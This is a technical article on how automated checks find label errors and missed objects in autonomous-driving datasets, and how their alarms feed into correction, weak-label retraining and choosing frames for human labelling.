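Fixy first links the boxes that belong to the same object. In each frame, it pairs a lidar detector's box with a human-drawn box if the two overlap enough, and it links boxes from one frame to the next in the same way. The resulting track may contain boxes from the detector, from people or from both.

It then calculates features for each track, such as the volume of each box and the object's speed, which is the distance between the centres of two successive boxes divided by the time between them. For each class of object, Fixy fits a distribution to these values in the existing labels. By default, it uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve over every observed value and adds the curves together. For trucks, the total is high at volumes that many labelled trucks share and close to zero at volumes that none of them have.

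The score of a track is

score = (1/n) Σ ln f(pᵢ),

where n is the number of feature values, pᵢ is the likelihood of value i under its distribution, and f is a function that depends on the kind of error the user wants to find. To find missed labels, f normally leaves the likelihood unchanged.

In the paper's example, a detector found an unlabelled truck in two successive frames. Its boxes had volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres, with likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39, and its speed of 2 metres per second had a likelihood of 0.21. The score is

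(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17.

The number is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. It ranks the truck above a track that scores −2 and below one that scores −0.5. Dividing by n makes tracks of different lengths comparable. Without the division, a track with 100 boxes would score far lower than one with 10 because it adds up more logarithms, nearly all of them negative.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that adding the logarithms assumes the features are independent. The truck's two volumes are nearly the same measurement, but together they make up more than half of its score.

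When the user is looking for missed labels, f sets the likelihood to zero for any track that already contains a human-drawn box, which sends the track to the bottom of the list. The highest-scoring tracks are then unlabelled ones that the detector found and that behave like real objects. To look for the detector's errors, the user replaces each likelihood p with 1 − p, so that implausible tracks come first.

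This replacement doesn't exactly reverse the order. Suppose one track has likelihoods of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9, and another has 0.3 for all three features. The first track is less plausible, scoring −1.61 against −1.20. After the replacement, the scores are −1.54 and −0.36, so the second track ranks higher as a suspected error. The method tends to rank tracks whose features are all somewhat unlikely above tracks with a single very unlikely feature.

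### Errors found in two driving datasets

Kang and colleagues tested Fixy on 46 scenes from the public Lyft Level 5 dataset and 13 scenes from their own organisation. They found label errors in 32 of the Lyft scenes, although a leading labelling company had produced and checked the labels. In each of those scenes, at least one error was among Fixy's ten highest-ranked candidates.

The comparison methods ranked the alarms from a hand-written consistency check either randomly or by the detector's confidence. The table gives the share of real missed objects among the candidates inspected, up to ten from each ranking.

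| Ranking | Lyft, top ten | Lyft, first candidate | Internal data, top ten | Internal data, first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixy | 69% | 67% | 76% | 100% |
| Hand-written check, random order | 32% | 24% | 49% | 66% |
| Hand-written check, by confidence | 39% | 39% | 71% | 66% |

The Lyft percentages cover only scenes in which the researchers found errors. If Fixy had also proposed ten candidates in each of the other 14 scenes, all of them wrong, its precision over the whole set would be 48%. The hand-written check's precision would fall in the same proportion, so Fixy would still be more precise.

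The internal results rest on much less data, because the researchers concentrated on a single scene that had failed an audit. To measure recall, they searched one 15-second scene exhaustively and found 24 missing tracks. Fixy had ranked 18 of them (75%) in the top ten for their class. Even if the 24 tracks were independent, the 95% confidence interval would still run from 53% to 90%. The organisation's own auditors had missed one of the errors Fixy found, a motorcycle that was visible close to the vehicle for less than a second.

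In a separate test on five Lyft scenes, the researchers first removed everything that three hand-written checks, including the flicker check, could find, then used Fixy to search for the detector's remaining errors. Of Fixy's top ten candidates per scene, 82% were real errors, compared with 42% for uncertainty sampling, which picks detections with confidence near a threshold. With at most 50 candidates per method, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large. Some of the errors Fixy found had high confidence, up to 95%, as did some of those found by the hand-written checks.

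### How the method treats a car in deep snow

A distribution fitted to existing labels describes the objects people labelled, which may not include everything on the road. Suppose a team fits its distributions to summer data, in which car boxes average 12 cubic metres with a standard deviation of 2. A car 4.5 metres long, 1.8 wide and 1.5 high has a box of 12.2 cubic metres. Deep snow might enlarge the box to 4.7 by 2.0 by 1.9 metres, or 17.9 cubic metres, nearly three standard deviations above the average.

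For simplicity, take the likelihood of a volume to be the height of a bell curve at that volume divided by its peak. The snow-covered car then gets about 0.014. An ordinary car might get 0.8, and both are parked, with a likelihood of 0.6 for their speed. Over two frames, the scores are:

| Parked car | Volume, volume, speed | Score as a missed label | Score as a detector error |
|---|---|---|---|
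| Without snow | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 | −0.32 | −1.38 |
| In deep snow | 0.014, 0.014, 0.6 | −3.02 | −0.31 |

Candidates with higher scores appear earlier in the list, so if the detector found both cars and the labellers missed both, the auditor would see the ordinary car early and might never reach the snow-covered one. In the search for detector errors, the correct box around the snow-covered car would rank as more suspicious than the box around the ordinary car. A team that deleted the top candidates without checking them would discard the examples its training set needs most.

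Fixy can miss errors that are common in the labels, because it learns what is normal from those labels. If labellers usually draw a box around only the part of a car that sticks out of the snow, those small boxes become normal and a correct one looks too large. If they usually skip buried cars, the learned distribution contains none. Kang notes in *Monitoring and Quality Assurance in Complex ML Deployments with Assertions* that labellers consistently miss certain objects. Fixy also can't score a car for which the detector draws no box, and the researchers set it to drop any track with two or fewer detections.

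A team could fit a separate distribution for winter scenes, but it would need winter labels first. It could also choose features that snow changes less. In the example, snow adds 47% to the volume of the box but only 4% to its length.

Unusual shapes have already caused disagreements of this kind in real data. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) uses a vision-language model to identify a vehicle in an image and infer its factory dimensions, then compares them with the label. In the Waymo dataset, the label for a Ford pickup was 2.72 metres high, 0.92 metres more than expected, apparently because its antenna stuck out. The label for a Toyota Prius was 0.4 metres wider than expected because the box included its mirrors. Neither label is wrong if boxes should include everything attached to the vehicle. Labelling instructions have to specify whether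 boxes include attachments, and snow on a roof, before software can distinguish errors from correct boxes.

### Missing labels in public datasets

The number of missing labels in a dataset depends heavily on which objects should be labelled. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabelled four widely used datasets, including the street scenes of KITTI and Cityscapes. Some annotators marked every object they could see, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people then judged each object's class.

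The researchers counted missing labels in two ways. The loose count includes objects of any size whose class has a probability of at least 50%, estimated from the annotators' answers. The strict count includes only objects with a probability of at least 80% and a height of at least 40 pixels. Each percentage is the number of missing labels divided by the number of original labels.

| Dataset | Original labels | Missing, loose count | Missing, strict count |
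|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 22,710 (57.4%) | 961 (2.4%) |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 5,249 (8.4%) | 2,229 (3.6%) |
| COCO | 36,781 | 16,219 (44.1%) | 2,685 (7.3%) |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 3,654 (11.6%) | 761 (2.4%) |

KITTI has so many missing labels in the loose count partly because its creators deliberately left objects unlabelled in areas they marked "don't care". Those omissions followed the dataset's rules, but a distribution fitted to the labels would still lack those objects. In a sample of KITTI images, experts found that the original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects and the new labels still missed 11.6%.

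Detectors seem to learn to repeat such omissions. RT-DETR-L, trained on the original KITTI labels, scored an mAP of 78.5 against those labels but only 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects from their names, scored 29.2 against the original labels and 39.4 against the new ones. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that the detectors fine-tuned on KITTI had become biased towards its original labels.

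### Ranking possible label errors by confidence

The same study tested whether software could have found the missing, misplaced and misclassified labels. The simplest method is to review every detection that matches no label. A second method ranks these detections by the detector's confidence. The other three are specialised. ObjectLab scores disagreements between detections and labels, MetaDetect trains another model to predict whether each detection is right, and loss inspection looks for labels that produce a large training penalty. The table uses the loose definition of an error.

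| Method | KITTI precision | KITTI recall | Cityscapes precision | Cityscapes recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every unmatched detection | 1.8% | 99.99% | 1.5% | 99.6% |
| Ranked by confidence | 56.6% | 62.3% | 28.1% | 43.8% |
| ObjectLab | 41.0% | 33.5% | 24.0% | 38.8% |
| MetaDetect | 51.2% | 15.9% | 24.1% | 33.5% |
| Loss inspection | 21.3% | 24.8% | 18.9% | 41.5% |

Ranking by confidence beat all three specialised methods. Loss inspection required a different detector, so its result is less comparable. The researchers chose each ranking's threshold using the correct answers, so a team without those answers would probably do somewhat worse.

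Earlier experiments showed that a detector's confidence is a poor guide to which objects it misses, but a confident box with no matching label suggests that the person labeling the image missed an object.

Penquitt and colleagues didn't test Fixy, so we don't know whether it would beat a confidence ranking on these datasets. In the 2022 experiments, Fixy beat one by 30 percentage points on the Lyft data but by only 5 on the internal data. Kang and colleagues say their internal detector gave better-calibrated predictions because it had trained on audited labels. Learned distributions may therefore help most when the detector's confidence is unreliable.

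All these methods depend on a detector to propose the missing object. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) studied this limit in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, using pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images. Under one definition, 330 pedestrians had a missing or badly placed label. The detector YOLOX missed 44% of them, and Cascade R-CNN missed 21%. When the researchers included smaller pedestrians, up to 66% of the errors went unnoticed.

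*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) instead trains an error detector on labels with deliberately added errors, and reports better results than existing methods on both simulated and real errors. The 2026 comparison didn't include this method, but found that methods that did well on simulated errors struggled with real ones.

### Vision-language models as label auditors

A general model trained on many kinds of images may recognise an object that is rare in a team's own labels. *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025) used vision-language models to check disagreements between a detector and the labels. The model receives the part of the image around a disputed box and judges whether the box contains the named object and fits it well.

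About 30% of the labels in a KITTI test set contained deliberately introduced errors. The precision and recall below are for the detector and judge together. The last column gives the share of the misplaced boxes sent to the judge that it recognised.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Misplaced boxes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 80% | 59% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 83% | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 89% | 45% | 14% |
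| The same, fine-tuned to give reasons | 94% | 92% | 90% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash 2.0 recognised about 95% of the wrong classes but were much worse at judging whether a box fitted. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Fine-tuning Llama on examples of corrupted labels removed most of this weakness. On nuImages, a larger driving dataset with errors in about 15% of its labels, the fine-tuned system reached 78% precision and 77% recall, although only 19% of the detector's proposals were real errors.

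Precision was much lower on the original KITTI labels, where real errors were rarer. The system flagged 71 labels, and 39 of them (55%) were real errors, mostly boxes around objects completely hidden by something else.

When the system cleaned the spoiled KITTI set, it deleted 696 of the 758 introduced errors, but also 46 correct labels. Vasa and colleagues say that such labels often belong to rare or ambiguous cases, and recommend that a person check the flagged labels. They also acknowledge that a detector can learn to reproduce a repeated label error, in which case the system never sends the wrong label to the judge. A vision-language model might still accept a snow-covered car that Fixy would rank as implausible, but this experiment can't show that because the researchers had removed heavily hidden objects from KITTI.

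### Software that proposes the rules

Some methods learn human-readable rules about a model's errors. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) uses rules of the form "if the model gives this class and a certain cue is present, the answer is wrong". An algorithm picks the cues from the model's training data. Discarding the flagged answers raises precision but lowers recall, because some of them were right.

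To recover some of the lost recall, Leiva and colleagues combined several models. Their program chooses which model to use for which class, to classify as many objects as possible while keeping conflicts, such as one object with two classes, below a limit. Over 15 sets of simulated aerial images with varying weather, the average F1 score was 13.6% higher than that of the best single model, a relative gain such as a rise from 0.50 to 0.57. The rules still come from training data, so they can't include a cue that first appears once the system is in use.

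A language model can also turn written labelling instructions into checks. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Uber for people who write or label text. It splits the instructions into single rules and sorts them by difficulty. Ordinary code checks the format, a small language model checks simple rules such as whether a message includes a greeting, and a larger one checks matters of judgement such as tone.

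On artificial conversations with one planted error each, precision was between 62% and 67% and recall was about 91%. Format checks made no errors, but precision on matters of judgement was only 40%, or three false alarms for every two correct flags. During a month of real use, annotators accepted and fixed 82% of the flagged errors and dismissed the rest as false alarms. Some of the accepted flags may still have been wrong, and Malreddy and colleagues note that improvements to the interface and the annotators' growing experience may have raised the acceptance rate.

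Nobody has yet measured this approach on boxes in images. It would save a developer from writing each check by hand, but it would produce no check for snow-covered cars if the instructions didn't mention snow.

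## Using the alarms to correct and retrain a model

When a check raises an alarm, a team can correct the model's output, train the model on the correction, or send the frame to a person for labelling. The last two uses change the model and can make it worse, while correcting the output leaves it as it was.

### Filling a gap in a track

The library that Kang and colleagues built in 2020 proposes a correction when one of its consistency checks fails. If an object's class changes in a few frames, the library proposes the class the object had in most frames. If a box appears too briefly, the library can propose deleting it. If an object vanishes and soon returns, the library proposes adding boxes in the gap, but the developer has to supply the rule for placing them.

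The simplest rule draws a straight line between the boxes on either side of the gap. In the ten-frame example, the left edge of car A's box was at 130 pixels in frame 4 and at 160 in frame 7, and the detector missed the car in between. For frame t, the rule gives

left edge = 130 + (t − 4)/(7 − 4) × (160 − 130),

which is 140 in frame 5 and 150 in frame 6. The same formula works for the box's top edge, width and height. Both positions are exactly right because the car moved at a constant speed. A plain average of the two known positions would put the box at 145 in both frames. That is 5 pixels off, but the overlap with the true box is still 0.90.

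The same rule would also draw boxes for car B, which was behind a lorry in frames 4 to 6. Those boxes might help software that plans a vehicle's path, because the hidden car is still there. But they would be wrong as training labels, because the pixels inside them show a lorry.

The rule of taking the most common class fails when the model is wrong most of the time. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software never classed the woman as a pedestrian, so this rule would have made the output steadier but still wrong.

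Filling gaps can improve accuracy as well as stability. Zhang and Wang (2016), in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking*, copied detections into neighbouring frames by following the motion of the pixels, and lowered the confidence with each copy. Both detectors they tested became more accurate, and the tracks had fewer interruptions.

### How long to keep a missing object

Interpolation needs the frame in which the object returns, but a system in a moving car has to decide in frame 5 whether car A is still there. *Albireo* does this with a Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates an object's position, size and motion and predicts where it will be next. The estimate becomes less certain with every frame without a matching detection.

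If the detector misses a confirmed object, *Albireo* outputs the predicted box, provided the last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5. It does this for at most two frames in a row and then deletes the object. In pilot tests, limits of five or eight frames reduced accuracy because boxes stayed on the screen after they stopped matching anything.

A simple model shows why the limit has to be short. Suppose a detector has a 5% chance of missing a visible car if it found the car in the previous frame, and a 50% chance if it missed the car in that frame. The car itself has a 1% chance of leaving the view in each frame.

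| Frames missed in a row | Chance that the car is still in view |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 8 | 3% |

A box drawn in the second missed frame is usually right, but by the eighth it is almost always wrong. A vehicle that acts on a wrong box may brake for a car that is no longer there.

The best limit in frames also depends on the frame rate. *Albireo*'s test clips had five labelled frames per second, so two frames lasted 0.4 seconds and eight lasted 1.6. At 30 frames per second, two frames last only 0.07 seconds.

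On 200 dashcam clips, filling in missed objects raised *Albireo*'s average precision at an overlap of 0.5 from 0.577 to 0.617. This comparison overstates the benefit of filling gaps. The version without gap filling deleted a confirmed object after a single miss, and it ran the detector on fewer frames because *Albireo* skips some to save energy. The same detector scored 0.609 when run on every frame without tracking. With two other detectors, the complete system scored 0.5 to 1.2 points lower than plain detection.

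The complete system lost 3.7 to 4.8 points with all three detectors on the stricter measure, which averages over overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. The predicted boxes were in roughly the right place but fitted less well.

### Training on the corrected output

A corrected output can also serve as a weak label, a training label that comes from a rule instead of a person. Kang and colleagues retrained three models this way. For the traffic video, they retrained a detector that had learned from photographs on 1,000 frames from the street camera, 750 with a flicker alarm and 250 chosen at random. For the driving data, they used the lidar detector's boxes to label objects for the camera detector. They retrained the heart-rhythm classifier on 1,000 weak labels.

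| Task | Measure | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic video | mAP | 34.4 | 49.9 | 45% |
| Driving | mAP | 10.6 | 14.1 | 33% |
| Heart rhythm | Accuracy | 70.7% | 72.1% | 2% |

The paper's text gives the gain for traffic video as 46.4%, but its table implies 45%, and rounding can't explain the difference. Either way, the gain is large for training that needed no new human labels. The driving result, however, depended indirectly on human labels, because the lidar detector had been trained on 350 labelled scenes.

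The experiment doesn't show how much the correction itself contributed. A detector trained on photographs may get better at video just from training on it, even if nobody fills the gaps. To separate the two effects, a team would have to train another copy on the detector's uncorrected boxes from the same camera.

*Automatic adaptation of object detectors to new domains using self-training* (RoyChowdhury, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2019) compares three sets of boxes for retraining a detector. It adapts a pedestrian detector from clear daytime scenes to rain, fog, night and other conditions, and a face detector from photographs to surveillance video. All versions kept training on the original labelled images. The first added the detector's own confident boxes, the second added only boxes that a tracker had placed where the detector missed the object, and the third added both, after removing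 tracks shorter than ten frames. The table gives average precision at an overlap of 0.5, averaged over five training runs.

| Labels from the new videos | Pedestrians | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 15.7 |
| Confident detections | 26.2 | 17.3 |
| Boxes added by the tracker | 26.3 | 11.7 |
| Both | 27.1 | 17.3 |
| Both, with softened labels (best setting) | 28.6 | 20.8 |

For pedestrians, training on confident detections alone gave 92% of the gain from training on both those detections and the tracker's boxes. For faces, adding the tracker's boxes made no measurable difference, although the version with them also trained on fewer than half as many images. If the same is true of the street video, most of Kang and colleagues' 15.5-point gain came from training on the new camera's images and little came from the filled gaps.

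Training on the tracker's boxes alone made the face detector worse than no retraining at all. RoyChowdhury and colleagues think this was partly because many real faces were left unlabeled. Keeping only the most confident labels can also hurt performance. When they accepted only face detections with confidence above 0.9, the combined version scored 11.7 instead of 17.3, probably because training treated the rejected faces as background.

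Softened labels helped more than the tracker did. Instead of labelling every box 1, RoyChowdhury and colleagues used

label = λs + (1 − λ),

where s is the detector's confidence, or the confidence threshold if the box came from the tracker. With λ at 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, a face detected with a confidence of 0.83 gets a label of 0.88, and a face that only the tracker found gets 0.65. Training then pushes the detector's score for an uncertain box towards 0.65 instead of 1, so a wrong label does less harm.

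Newer methods try to filter out wrong labels before training. *FATE* (2026), which trains detectors for event cameras, accepts a track only if it contains at least six boxes at 20 per second or twelve at 40 per second, about 0.3 seconds in both cases. In *Real-World Point Tracking with Verifier-Guided Pseudo-Labeling*, Aydemir, Güney and Xie (2026) trained a separate model to evaluate several trackers in each frame and keep the most reliable prediction. Their method tracks single points rather than boxes, but in both cases a tracker that works well in one scene may fail in the next. *AdaptAV* (2026) uses a stronger model instead of a rule such as a minimum track length. A vehicle uploads its camera stream to the cloud, where a large model guides the retraining of the small one on board.

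### Choosing the frames that people label

Active learning means labelling the examples a model is likely to learn most from. The usual method, uncertainty sampling, selects the examples with the least confident predictions, so it misses confident errors. A team can also select frames that set off alarms, but if it runs several checks, it has to decide how many frames to take from each.

Kang and colleagues treat choosing which frames to label as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about them by playing. Each frame corresponds to a machine, and the improvement from labelling it corresponds to the payout. A frame's features are its severity scores from the checks. With three checks, a frame might have the features (2, 0, 0.9), meaning that two cars flickered, no boxes appeared only briefly, and three overlapping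 boxes had a top confidence of 0.9. Labelling the hundredth similar frame improves the model less than labelling the tenth.

An existing bandit algorithm has a mathematical guarantee for such problems, but it needs to know what each frame is worth. Finding that out would mean labelling the frame and retraining the model. Kang and colleagues' own algorithm, BAL, avoids this by assuming that frames with similar severity scores are interchangeable, that higher severity means a larger benefit, and that fewer alarms mean higher accuracy. It has no guarantee, so they tested it by experiment. It works as follows:

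1. In the first round, BAL picks frames at random from those that raised alarms, people label them, and the team retrains the model.
2. The team runs the checks again and calculates how far the number of alarms from each check has fallen.
3. BAL divides 75% of the next round's frames among the checks in proportion to these falls. Within each check, it favours frames with high severity scores.
4. It spreads the other 25% evenly over the checks, so that none goes unexplored.
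5. If no check's alarms fell by at least 1%, BAL falls back on random or uncertainty sampling.

Suppose a team can label 100 frames per round. After the last round, flicker alarms fell by 20%, brief-appearance alarms fell by 10%, and overlap alarms did not fall. BAL divides 75 frames in proportion to these drops, giving 50, 25 and 0, and splits the other 25 evenly, about eight each. The totals are about 58 frames for flicker, 33 for brief appearances and 8 for overlap.

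This favours errors that training can reduce. If an alarm goes off because a dirty lens hides cars completely, labelling more of those examples won't make it less frequent, and BAL soon stops choosing them. But alarms for a rare case may also not become less frequent at first, because the model has seen too few examples, and BAL would then choose fewer of the examples that the model needs.

On the street video, BAL reached an mAP of 62% with 40% fewer labels than random or uncertainty sampling. After five rounds it was 1.5 points ahead of both. Kang and colleagues ran each trial only twice because of the cost of labels. They labelled 100 frames per round, up to 500 in all. If they compared whole rounds, 40% fewer means 300 frames instead of 500, and one more round for BAL would have cut the saving to 20%.

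On the driving data, with eight runs, BAL again beat random and uncertainty sampling. Only one check was available for the heart recordings, but choosing examples from its alarms beat random sampling and generally matched or beat uncertainty sampling. On both video tasks, BAL was ahead of sampling evenly from all the alarms by the last round. Still, much of the benefit may come from simply choosing examples that set off alarms, which is far easier to set up than the bandit.

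Human labels also improved the detector more than weak labels did. The detector reached 62% with a few hundred human-labelled frames from the street, compared with 49.9% after training on 1,000 weakly labelled frames.

### When fewer alarms mean a worse detector

BAL's third assumption is that fewer alarms mean higher accuracy. This can be badly wrong, because a detector that never finds a car never sets off the flicker check.

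Zhang and Wang define a measure of flicker with exactly this property:

fragment error = (1/N) Σ f_k / (t_k − 1).

N is the number of objects, t_k is the number of frames in which object k is present, and f_k is the number of times its status changes between detected and missed. Car A is missed in frames 5 and 6 of ten, so its status changes twice and its error is 2/9, or 0.22. If the detector found it in every second frame, the error would be 1. If the detector never found it, the error would be 0, the same as for perfect detection.

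Raising the confidence threshold has a similar effect. The table shows the number of gaps and appearances of up to five frames for the earlier car, assuming independent scores. The car is in view for 300 frames, and its score averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.06.

| Threshold | Frames in which the detector finds the car | Flicker alarms | Brief-appearance alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% | 14 | 3 |
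| 0.60 | 50% | 72 | 72 |
| 0.75 | 0.6% | 0.06 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 0.002% | 0 | 0.005 |

Someone who chose the threshold with the fewest alarms would pick 0.85, where the detector almost never finds the car. Adding the second check doesn't prevent this. Even a modest change in the wrong direction, from 0.60 to 0.75, removes nearly all the alarms.

Zhang and Wang also measured how stability correlates with accuracy by running two detectors, each with eight combinations of methods, on 16 videos. Accuracy had a relatively low correlation with flicker and with two other kinds of instability, and no method was best for both accuracy and stability. Copying boxes between frames mostly improved accuracy, while smoothing them with a tracker mostly improved stability. The detectors are old, but the flaw in the measure doesn't depend on the detector.

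In Kang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose as BAL chose frames by their alarms. BAL uses the alarm count only to choose which frames people label, and training on those labels penalises the detector for every car it misses. The detector is therefore unlikely to learn to avoid alarms by missing cars. If the alarms select frames that don't help training, the team wastes part of its labelling budget.

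Weak labels offer less protection, especially when the rule deletes boxes. Suppose a detector finds a snow-covered car in only one frame out of 50. The brief-appearance check raises an alarm, the correction removes the box, and retraining teaches the detector to treat the car as background. The new detector then misses the car in all 50 frames, so the check raises no alarm. The minimum track lengths in *FATE* and in RoyChowdhury and colleagues' experiments carry the same risk, since they remove rarely detected objects along with false boxes. A team can reduce the risk by having a person review deletions and automating only the filling of gaps.

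### What labelled data to hold back

To tell whether a fall in alarms is an improvement, the team must test the model on labelled data not used in training. They should choose most of it at random from the camera's output, because a test set of flagged frames would leave out every car that the detector misses without raising an alarm. With 400 separate cars, chance alone moves a measured recall of 95% by about one percentage point, so measuring small changes requires a larger set.

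All frames from one video must stay on the same side of the split. *WeVisOne-VL* (Liang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a vision-language model from Tencent, describes keeping each image, its near-duplicates and all labels derived from it in the same part of the data. The researchers also reserve a fixed monitoring set, which they use neither for training nor for setting thresholds.

A random sample contains few rare cases, so the team also needs a separate labelled set for each rare case it knows about, such as snow-covered cars. It should also keep some of the original test data. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026) warns that repeated retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it learned earlier. A detector retrained on snow all winter may do worse in summer, and the alarms and test images collected in winter would not show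 this.

### Systems that collect their own failures

Companies that run vehicle fleets have described loops of this kind for years, but most of the public evidence comes from the companies themselves. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) repeats figures of more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving data for Tesla and more than 100 million miles for Waymo. It also describes a separate model at Waymo that flags poor driving and feeds those cases into a simulator. The mileage figures measure how much data goes into the loops, but not how many repeated errors the loops have removed.

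After each training round, Liang and colleagues group the model's errors by properties such as object size and concealment, and people review typical cases. The team corrects wrong labels. When a label was right, the team gives similar images more weight or uses them to guide the search for new ones. A disagreement between the model and a label only triggers a review, and unresolved cases stay out of training. This helps keep the model's repeated errors from becoming its next training labels.

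In *Mcity Data Engine*, Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues (2025) looked for more examples of pedestrians and cyclists in video from roadside cameras in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They ran five general detectors that search for objects by name, and counted an object only if at least three of the five agreed. They kept only frames with several pedestrians or cyclists, which discarded 99.34% of the stream. They then labelled 100 of the selected frames by hand, bringing the number of labelled pedestrians and cyclists to 2,352. They report a 106% increase, but the 1,260 labels they list for the original set would make it 87%.

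Unlike selection by alarm, selection by name can find objects that the team's own detector misses in every frame. However, the best of the five detectors found only 44% of the pedestrians and cyclists in the labelled images, so a three-vote rule probably discards many frames that contain them.

Some systems test whether a failure is systematic before retraining the model. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) does this for deployed small language models. It sorts logged failures into groups, marks which ones training could fix, and sends new test inputs to the model to confirm each weakness. In its experiments, retraining on all the data without this selection made the model much worse at the first stage with noisy data.

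Two other projects tested parts of such a loop, though not in deployed systems. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) used groups of past failures to warn of new ones. On car-crash videos unlike those it was built from, its monitor had an F1 score of 77.9%, compared with 25.2% for a trained video classifier. The paper also used the groups to guide data collection, but it presents both uses as proofs of concept. *CorrectAD* (2025) generates artificial video to match a driving planner's failures, then retrains the planner on the old and new data together. Its success depends on how realistic the video is, and limited realism was the main weakness of synthetic snow.

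### Which causes each use can repair

No experiment has measured these remedies separately for each cause. The table rests on how they work and on the results above.

| Cause | Correcting the output | Training on weak labels | Having people label flagged frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain shift from photographs to video | Hides short gaps, but the detector keeps making them | Helps, by 15.5 points on one street | Helps |
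| Missing case, such as a snow-covered car | No help if the detector never draws a box | Helps only if the detector sometimes finds the car, or another sensor does | Helps if something brings the frame to a person |
| Brief noise, such as a passing snowflake | Bridges the gap | May help if part of the car is visible | May help if part of the car is visible |
| Lasting noise, such as fog | Leaves stale boxes if the limit is too long | Helps only where the detector still finds some objects | Helps if a person can still see the object |

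RoyChowdhury and colleagues' pedestrian results suggest that weak labels can help with several causes of repeated mistakes at once, since their new videos included rain, fog and darkness. Night scenes, though, remained difficult for every version of the detector.

Missing training cases need the most care because BAL's exploration doesn't find all of them. The 25% it sets aside comes only from frames that raised an alarm, so a person never gets to label a snow-covered car that sets off no alarm. To find such cars, a team has to label some frames without alarms too, or search the recordings for them by name.
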